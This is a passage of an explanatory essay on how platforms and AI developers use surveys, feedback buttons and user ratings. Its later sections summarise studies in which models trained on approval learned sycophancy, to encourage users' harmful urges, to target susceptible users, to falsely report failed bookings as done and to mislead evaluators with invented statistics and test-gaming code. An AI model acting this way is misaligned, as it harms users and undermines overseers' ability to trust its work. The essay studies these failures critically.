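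The predictions are often weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in what people say. Such predictions can still improve recommendations on average when a platform makes billions of them. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a question about whether a post was "worth your time" to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. But a prediction this weak is often wrong for an individual viewer, who normally can't see or correct it.

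Whoever writes the question also affects the result. Several platforms found that people answered "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also got mostly fours and fives on five-point scales, which may be why one YouTube survey offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" above a single negative option. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Users who answered had little way of knowing they were helping to justify a policy on misinformation.

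Ruth's survey asked about the assistant as a whole, and answers to such general questions rarely change anything specific. Two platforms at the workshop used overall satisfaction to judge new versions of their products, but participants agreed that most ranking changes affected satisfaction too little to detect. If a new version's harsh refusals led one user in fifty to rate it a full point lower, the average rating would fall by only 0.02. The company would need a very large number of answers to notice the drop, and it still wouldn't know that the refusals had caused it.

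### A questionnaire in a short-video feed

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a system that continuously adjusts a ranking model using survey answers. Most of them work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. After a viewer watches at least seven seconds or half of a video, the app may show the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with the answers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain".

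The app shows this question in about 0.5 per cent of views, and people click on it less than 2 per cent of the time. A million views therefore yield fewer than 100 answers, while every view produces data on what the person watched or skipped. If a single model learned from both in the usual way, the behavioural data would far outweigh the answers.

Li and colleagues therefore train a separate part of the network on the survey answers. It builds on what the main model has learned about users and videos, but its training can't alter the main model directly. It learns to score videos that people called satisfying above those they did not. A form of direct preference optimisation then shifts the main model's ranking in the same direction. Only the main model's scores determine what people see.

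For seven days, the researchers compared the system with the existing ranking model on 5.1 per cent of the platform's main traffic, in two parts of the service.

| Measure | Change in first setting (%) | Change in second setting (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93 | +0.53 |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65 | −1.13 |
| Watch time | +0.56 | +0.46 |
| Time spent in the app | +0.40 | +0.34 |
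| Videos forwarded | +2.18 | +2.05 |

The answers did improve, so the questionnaire had some effect on what people saw. But Li and colleagues introduced it because watch time is a noisy and biased proxy for satisfaction, and they still list watch time and time in the app among their measures of user satisfaction and interpret the increases as "sustained user value". They also defend the questionnaire's validity by showing that satisfied viewers watched and interacted more than usual. This is some evidence that people weren't clicking carelessly, but it can't show that the questionnaire detects what watch time misses, such as when someone spends an evening watching videos and later wishes they had slept instead.

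Li and colleagues say they want the question to capture the viewer's immediate experience of the current video, not their long-term interests or values. The answer is therefore evidence of the kind of preference that Sharma and colleagues call shallow. A viewer who wants to spend less time on the app can't express that with any of the three answers.

A seven-day test can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Both experiments measured activity, which is not the same as value to the user, but they show how much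 a conclusion can depend on how long the company measures.

### Who answers

Surveying a random sample of users has an advantage over counting clicks, because a small share of users often accounts for most clicks and likes. But the people who choose to answer are not a random sample. If 80 per cent of an assistant's users are satisfied and the dissatisfied ones are three times as likely to answer, only about 57 per cent of respondents will be satisfied.

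| | Users | Share who answer (%) | Answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satisfied | 800,000 | 2 | 16,000 |
| Dissatisfied | 200,000 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 28,000 |

The company sees 16,000 satisfied answers out of 28,000, or 57 per cent. If ten times as many users answered at the same rates, the figure would still be 57 per cent but would look more precise.

Response bias can also make users look more satisfied than they are. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a large recommendation system at Google in which people answered roughly 2 per cent of surveys. The response rate was higher for items that people rated highly. If 6 per cent of the satisfied users in the example answered, but only 2 per cent of the dissatisfied ones, the survey would show 92 per cent satisfied, and the company might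 see no reason to change anything.

The bias harms a ranking system most when it differs between kinds of content. Suppose news and music videos each satisfy 80 per cent of viewers. Music viewers answer at the same rate whether they are satisfied or not, but dissatisfied news viewers answer three times as often as satisfied ones. A model trained on the answers would estimate that music satisfies 80 per cent of viewers and news only 57 per cent, and the platform would show less news.

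A company can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. In the example, each satisfied answer stands for 50 users, because one in 50 satisfied users responds, and each dissatisfied answer stands for about 17. Multiplying the answers by these weights gives the original 800,000 satisfied and 200,000 dissatisfied users. But the company needs to know the two response rates, which it can't observe because the people who didn't answer haven't said whether they were satisfied.

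Christakopoulou and colleagues estimate the chance that a person will answer a survey from what the company knows, such as the user's recent activity, the item's topic and the time of day. One model predicts both whether a person will answer and how satisfied they are. Answers from people who were unlikely to respond count for more in training. The researchers limit the weights so that a few rare responders can't dominate, which leaves some of the bias in place. Prediction errors on held-back answers fell for people with a low estimated chance of responding and did not rise for the others. In a live experiment, dissatisfying experiences also fell overall, with larger improvements among groups that seldom answered.

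The correction assumes that people who look alike in the data are about equally satisfied, whether or not they answer. If two landlords use an assistant in the same way and only the angry one fills in the survey, no weighting of the recorded answers will reveal that the other was content. The researchers could check their predictions only against people who had answered at least once. To learn about the rest, a company would have to persuade a random group of them to respond, perhaps by paying them, and compare their answers with its predictions.

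### Ranking posts by what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users in the United States what they wanted Twitter to show them, which is different from asking whether they enjoyed a tweet. At the time of the survey, in February 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply to, share, linger on or otherwise engage with them.

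A browser extension hid the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each participant while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The chronological list reflects whom people chose to follow, so differences between the two lists show what the algorithm added.

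The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. A positive number means the algorithm's selection has more of the given quality.

| What participants reported | Algorithm compared with chronological list |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Own opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
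| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one. They liked its political tweets less, although experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each reader from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the reader most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's list. However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply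 without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

No one used this third list, which the researchers assembled after the survey from a small pool of tweets. An engagement algorithm had picked half of the pool, and the list could include a civil tweet from the other side only if the pool contained one. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey. The experiment is good evidence that engagement and stated wishes can diverge, but weaker evidence of what a whole platform would look like if it followed stated wishes.

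It also does not settle whether a platform should follow people's survey answers or their behavior. A survey gives people a chance to reflect, whereas someone may linger on an infuriating tweet before thinking about it. But people may tell researchers that they want worthier material than they would actually read. And a person who asks for fewer opposing views gets more control over their feed but may end up understanding politics less well. In the terms used for Ruth, they gain causal power but may lose epistemic access.

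The conflict between engagement and what people say matters to them has persisted since Twitter became X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users of X and which of those values the ranking amplified. They attribute the feed's misalignment with users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with.

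Designers can also ask people what they want before a system exists. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey, first presented in 2023, of 179 students at a network of universities that was planning a dashboard with AI recommendations. Students rated the importance of twelve features on a five-point scale. The median rating was 5 for an explanation of the criteria behind a result and 4 for ten other features, including the ability to influence the result and to restore the original settings.

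Asking this early lets people request a control that nobody has built, such as an undo button, which they couldn't do by rating a finished product. But the students didn't have to choose between features. When eleven of twelve features score 4 or 5, the scores do little to help designers who can build only three. If a survey made students trade features off against each other, designers would rely less on their own preferences.

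### Whether the buttons work

A survey answer usually affects a person's own recommendations only through a model, if at all. Buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" are supposed to change those recommendations directly. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit organisation, tested whether YouTube's buttons did so. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* covers 22,722 participants and 567,880,195 recommended videos.

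Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* describes a study in which volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. When they pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four real signals, depending on the volunteer's test group, or nothing if the volunteer was in a control group. The researchers then checked how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected one, which involved reviewing about 40,000 pairs of videos.

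Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTubes user controls are ineffective*. Someone who blocked channels would therefore still get 57 unwanted recommendations for every 100 that someone in the control group received.

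Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people, and 39.3 per cent felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations. The experiment suggests that this was not strictly true, because every button had some effect, but that most of what they had rejected did keep coming back.

*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the criticism, saying that Mozilla's method did not account for how its controls actually work. The objection has some merit, since someone who dislikes one badly made video about tenancy law may still want others on the same subject, and a button that removed them all would go too far. But a viewer can't tell from the words "Not interested" whether they apply to this video, its maker or its topic. Whatever YouTube intended, people who pressed the button to stop similar videos mostly failed to stop them, and got no explanation when they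 pressed it.

The percentages describe YouTube in 2022, and the company may have changed how its buttons work since then. Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms, including YouTube, to offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling the user. This lets users in the EU opt out of personalised recommendations, but it doesn't help those who want to keep them and correct them.

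Few people use such controls. Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that only a few per cent of their users touched any control other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes when they had to switch the setting on, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Both groups had the same power to change the setting, so the company's choice of default determined what about a third of people saw. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold through measures such as prompting people or making controls easier to find.

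When people use a control, the company may also learn from it what other people would want. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts other people would dislike. Ranking posts with these predictions raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 per cent and reduced the spread of inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. Such predictions make rare clicks more useful, but they also give organised groups a reason to click the "X" on posts they want to hide from others. Some platforms respond by limiting how much such signals can count or by scoring how much they trust each user, so a person who uses the control honestly may have less influence than they think.

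### Feeling in control

Mozilla's control group had a button that did nothing, so the experiment could separate the effect of having a button from the effect of the button working. Most studies of feedback tools lack such a comparison. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to find out how companies ask for feedback on AI features and how they could do it better. They inspected 40 products, eight of which had no feedback tool. They then asked 24 eBay staff to evaluate a selection of the others and tested a new design with 13 eBay buyers and sellers.

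Most of the products did not tell users whether their feedback would train the model for everybody or adjust their own results, who would read it, or what other data the company would collect with it. Where there was a notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and sometimes after the software had already sent the vote. Many products did not let users change or withdraw feedback sent by mistake. These are failures of epistemic access, and several would take little work to fix.

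The new design let people choose from a list of common problems, add a comment and take back their feedback within six seconds. Participants said they were more confident that eBay paid attention to users and would try to fix problems because the tool seemed made for AI features. Most also liked the thank-you message, and several said it made them think the company would take their feedback seriously.

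Frik and colleagues tested a clickable mock-up. Participants imagined a problem with an AI feature, described it in the form and pressed "Send", but their feedback could not improve any deployed model because there was none behind the form. Their confidence therefore came from the wording and layout. The researchers suggest as a hypothesis that well-designed feedback tools could support a sense of agency and control, but they did not measure that feeling or any later change in a product.

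Some of Frik and colleagues' advice would increase real control. An "unsend" link gives people power over what they have submitted, but only if they notice it, and many participants missed it until the researchers pointed it out. A page explaining how the company uses feedback would help people decide whether to give any. Other advice could make people feel heard whether or not the company acts on their feedback. Frik and colleagues recommend assuring users that the company will take their feedback seriously, and they observe that the presence of small-print notices gives people confidence, even though people rarely read them.

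Two of the four authors work for eBay, which also funded the academic partners and plans to use some of the recommendations. The outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests to limit bias. But tests with thirteen eBay users aged 36 to 70 can only show where a form is confusing, not how a larger population would react to it.

A stronger test would borrow Mozilla's design, giving some users a feedback form that affects the assistant's later behaviour and others an identical form that has no effect. If both groups felt equally in control after a month, that feeling would not be evidence that the form worked. A company could also tell each person what it changed because of their report, or that it changed nothing. Some participants in the eBay study doubted that product teams would read their feedback or fix what they reported, and such replies would let them find out.

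### Asking the public for rules

Satisfaction surveys and feedback forms reach only users, so they miss Ruth's tenant, even though the assistant's letters affect him as much as they affect her. A survey of the general public can include people like him. It can also ask what rule an assistant should follow, such as whether it should point out a tenant's legal rights when it drafts a landlord's refusal.

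In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI assistant and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, merged similar ones and rewrote those with broad support as principles for training. The resulting constitution overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics.

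This is a more complete path from answer to change than most surveys offer, because the votes shaped the principles, which in turn shaped a working model. But that was a research model, and when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added only one principle from the exercise, encouraging respect for disability rights, to its product's constitution. Anthropic decided which of the statements participants had voted on would affect its customers.

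The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covers far more countries. According to Frik and colleagues' summary, 1,500 people from 75 countries gave structured feedback on more than 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, rating qualities such as factuality, safety and agreement with their values. Model rankings varied by individual, context and group, and average scores hid the preferences of minorities. So a developer who wants to follow "the public" has to decide whose answers to combine and how. PRISM makes that choice visible, but it is a resource for researchers and developers, who don't have to act on what participants said.

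In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of about 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the document. It adopted some of the proposals, postponed some and rejected others.

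All three exercises asked people what an AI system should do in general, which Ruth was never asked when she gave a thumbs-up. They also gave participants a better idea of what they were deciding than a star rating does, at least where the organisers showed them the rules or the competing answers. But participants had no power over whether the results were adopted. In the two company exercises, the company made that decision and also chose the questions, the sample and the method of combining answers.

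A company has reason to keep a veto, because a thousand people may support a rule that is illegal in some countries, technically impossible or unfair to a group too small to outvote them. But it could limit that veto before it sees the results, by promising to adopt any lawful and feasible rule that wins, say, three-quarters support in every group surveyed. An outside body could judge which rules are lawful and feasible. A rule about rent letters would then need the support of both tenants and landlords to become binding, and the company could not drop it merely because its customers preferred firmer letters.

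## Experiments on what happens when user approval is the target

Someone designed the thank-you message that reassured people in eBay's mock-up. Training an AI system to win users' approval can have a similar effect without anyone planning it, because the system may learn any behaviour that wins approval.

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it can involve disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the assistant flatters them by replying that they did what was right for them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after complaints that it was too flattering.

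The experiments test the hypothesis that training a system on user approval will lead it to win approval without serving the user, if it can. Feedback can still work well, because often the easiest way to please Ruth is to write her a better letter. But if a worse letter would please her more, her thumbs-up rewards the system for writing the worse one.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Companies have good reason to train on users' ratings, which are free, unlike the work of paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could do. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users in four situations.

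| Situation | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes an urge, such as gambling or theft, and likes encouragement | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, room, table or ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings after trying it | To leave out the risks |
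| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. Another language model then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. Unlike standard RLHF, this method doesn't need anyone to compare two answers to the same request. The researchers then collected new conversations with the retrained chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

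Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, despite the chatbot's safety training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wrote that she was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more tickets. The chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory so nobody would notice.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

In that first version, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for therapy, since many people value a hard truth, so they changed most of the users to stop rewarding it. As few as 2 per cent still gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful urges. Each conversation came with notes about the user, like an assistant's memory of earlier chats, and the notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage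 their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose sensible users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while susceptible users rate good advice 5 and encouragement 9. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 5 = 7.94
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
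- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

The last policy gets the best ratings. A company that tracked the average rating would see it rise by 0.08 points and have no reason to suspect a problem.

The chatbot could single out susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, susceptible users differed from the others only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who liked red. In another, both groups opened the conversation in the same way, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued. It made more mistakes in this variant, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

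People often want personalisation, but an assistant that can learn from Ruth's ratings that she likes short letters can also learn from them that she seldom checks letters that praise her judgement.

### Remedies that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding published safety-training examples of good and bad replies to the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The chatbot scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem solved. Even without the added examples, the tests were poor at detecting the problem. Scores often did not change after training on ratings, and the chatbot that singled out 2 per cent of users scored no differently from the original model.

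The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. In the therapy and political tasks, it caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed.

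Reading the model's reasoning didn't settle the matter either. The researchers had the chatbot write private notes before answering, and in them it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. In one, it reasoned that a restaurant owner recovering from addiction needed methamphetamine to keep his job. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt to get detailed ones.

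### How far the simulation carries over

The researchers wrote the instructions that made susceptible users reward harmful replies, so their experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many people would give them. Some situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give such ratings.

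The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. All of these are small models from 2024, and companies train their assistants on much more than thumbs-ups, so the rates of harm are weak evidence about any current product. A more capable model might recognise and refuse harmful requests more reliably, or might be better at working out which users to flatter.

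The booking result depends least on assuming that people are gullible, because anyone who can't see that the tool has failed will be pleased to read that the flight is booked. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of false report from their model of evaluators who see a clean error log, and in this experiment ordinary training on ratings produced it.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

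In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as evaluators to test whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at seeming right. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell the difference. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

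For the reading task, the researchers trained one model using a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using a reward model built from chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

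They then asked 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and ten students who knew Python, to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more for judging correctly. Neither group knew which model had produced an answer.

| Task and training signal | Judgements that were wrong, before → after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after (%) |
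|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the answers hardly became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

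Before training, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot because they defended one answer and concluded with the other. After training, they were consistent and backed by invented statistics or selected quotations. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which were the kind the model had learned to pass. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

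Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and did two kinds of task, and evaluators with a whole day might have caught more of the errors. But few people check an assistant's work for even three minutes, and Ruth would have had nine seconds to notice if hers cited a tenancy rule that doesn't exist.

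### Advice from a flattering assistant

Advice about a quarrel can't be tested the way a program can, so Cheng and colleagues compared language models' responses with people's. They gave 11 models thousands of questions and statements about personal matters, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

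Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how such support affects people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of the flattering replies, compared with the critical ones | First imagined conflict study (%) | Second imagined conflict study (%) | Real conflict (%) |
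|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief in being right | +62 | +43 | +25 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28 | −21 | −10 |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to make things better or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

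People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the first study of imagined conflicts and the study of real ones, they also trusted the flattering assistant 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it, but the reply affected their judgement of the conflict just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore offer little protection.

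The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that in the real-conflict study they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They included no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support. The gap could come from flattery making people more stubborn, condemnation making them more contrite, or both. Also, nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

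The experiments also didn't train any models. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, and even a mild preference for flattery could be enough. If an assistant wrote flattering and unflattering replies equally often, and users preferred the flattering ones by 55 per cent to 45, training with the penalty weight of 0.1 from the landlords' example would make it flatter users 88 per cent of the time.

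These studies measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did, but some evidence suggests that people do act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, reports that Luettgau and colleagues had people talk with an AI for 20 minutes, and that participants later said they had followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, however, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. That protects them only when bad advice comes with bad reasons, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained had learned to give better-sounding reasons.

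### When learning from users works

User feedback can still be useful to developers. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study taught a range of simulated robots by comparing short clips, and in most cases the behaviour that looked right to them was right. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, cites further successes, including chatbots that improved by learning from their own conversations after release and a machine translation system for which users' behaviour was a better guide than their star ratings.

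Kongsilp set out to test whether a small model could keep improving while in use, as it might on someone's phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. At night the model trained on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as good. Kongsilp varied the judge and ran 127 such "lives", some lasting a simulated year.

Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. In the first, the user always knew whether the purchase was right and reacted plainly.

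| What decided which attempts the model learned from | Average score after 14 days (0–100) |
|---|---:|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no learning) | 14.2 |

Training on the user's verdict worked well given how little feedback it provided. The verdict supplied at most seven training examples in two weeks, none of them from a failed attempt, and three of the five models trained on it scored between 54 and 61. Models that judged themselves improved quickly at first and then declined. In Kongsilp's year-long run of the version that also received the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended at 5.

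Real people are less direct about failures, so Kongsilp next used simulated users who were polite about them or moved on without comment. A separate small model, which he calls a feedback sense, scored their reactions to select which attempts to learn from. It scored polite goodbyes as praise, giving its top score to a shopper who got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. After learning from reactions like that on the first night, three of five assistant models almost entirely stopped buying anything.

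Kongsilp then changed the sense so that it first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and discarded the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, the share of polite goodbyes and complaints that it wrongly classified as success fell from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. After two weeks, four of five models now scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 of those that learned from the true outcome. The fifth dropped to zero after learning from a single polite goodbye.

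The gains didn't last, and by day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the models that were given the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting the other models to two a day.

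Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. The sense detected the customers' reactions correctly, but customers often sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done. As a result, four in five lessons came from failed tasks. Over 30 days, the larger of two models went from completing 23 per cent of test tasks to 4 per cent. When Kongsilp used the true outcome instead of the sense to judge the model's work, its completion rate still fell to 13 per cent. Most of its correct lessons then came from airline tasks, and it got worse at the others. Kongsilp suspects that such an uneven mix of lessons narrows a model's skills, but did not test this.

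Kongsilp suggests that systems that learn from their users should rely on a verdict only when the user can check the result, and learn nothing from an unclear one. They should also mix in verified outcomes where they exist and balance the repeated lessons across skills. If the model runs on a phone or similar device, the judge should be small too. The evidence for these rules is suggestive. All the users were simulated, most conditions had three to five runs, and Kongsilp built the last version of the sense after seeing where the previous one had failed. In WebShop, the models also mostly learned to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products. A larger model with subtler skills to learn may behave differently.

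### Which signals are safer to optimise

When users cannot check a result, their approval may be uninformative or misleading about whether the task succeeded. Before any training in the customer-service test, the sense detected approval after 50 per cent of successful retail tasks and 6 per cent of failed ones. Approval was about eight times as likely after a success, so it was good evidence of success. In the airline tasks, it detected approval after 6 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, so approval was five times as likely after a failure. One likely reason is that the assistant was supposed to refuse some airline customers' requests, and people seldom express thanks for a refusal.

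A check also has to cover what matters. The two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward were objective, and persuasion could not change their results, but training on them still produced programs that passed simple tests and failed the rest. A developer who rewarded Ruth's assistant for letters without spelling mistakes would have the same problem.

Waiting before asking for a rating gives the consequences time to appear. A traveller who gives a thumbs-up when the chatbot claims to have booked a flight would give a different rating after finding no booking at the airport, and Ruth's opinion of her letter changed overnight. None of these experiments compared early ratings with late ones, so the benefit of waiting is plausible but untested here. Kongsilp proposes learning from later events such as returned goods and cancelled bookings, which are more informative than a polite goodbye.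 But late signals are fewer, and other things that happened in the meantime may have affected them. Delay also gives a system more time to change what the user wants, as in the example where Ruth gets used to firm letters over a year.

The signal should therefore also be independent of the system's influence, so that the system can improve it only by doing the job better. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can't tailor its tricks to one of them as it could to a user. It can still learn tricks that work on most people, as Wen and colleagues found. Kongsilp's sense was independent in another way, because it stayed fixed while the model learned and was never shown the model's work. It could still pass on a false belief that the model had given the customer.

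For Ruth's letter, a developer might ignore the thumbs-up and look at whether the tenant renews his lease. Ruth can check that, it comes months later, and flattering her won't change it. For landlords who want to keep their tenants, it would be a better signal than their approval at six in the evening. But renewal depends on the tenant, and the assistant writes to him too, so an assistant trained on renewals could do well by exaggerating how hard it is to find another flat.

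## What the records of deployed assistants show

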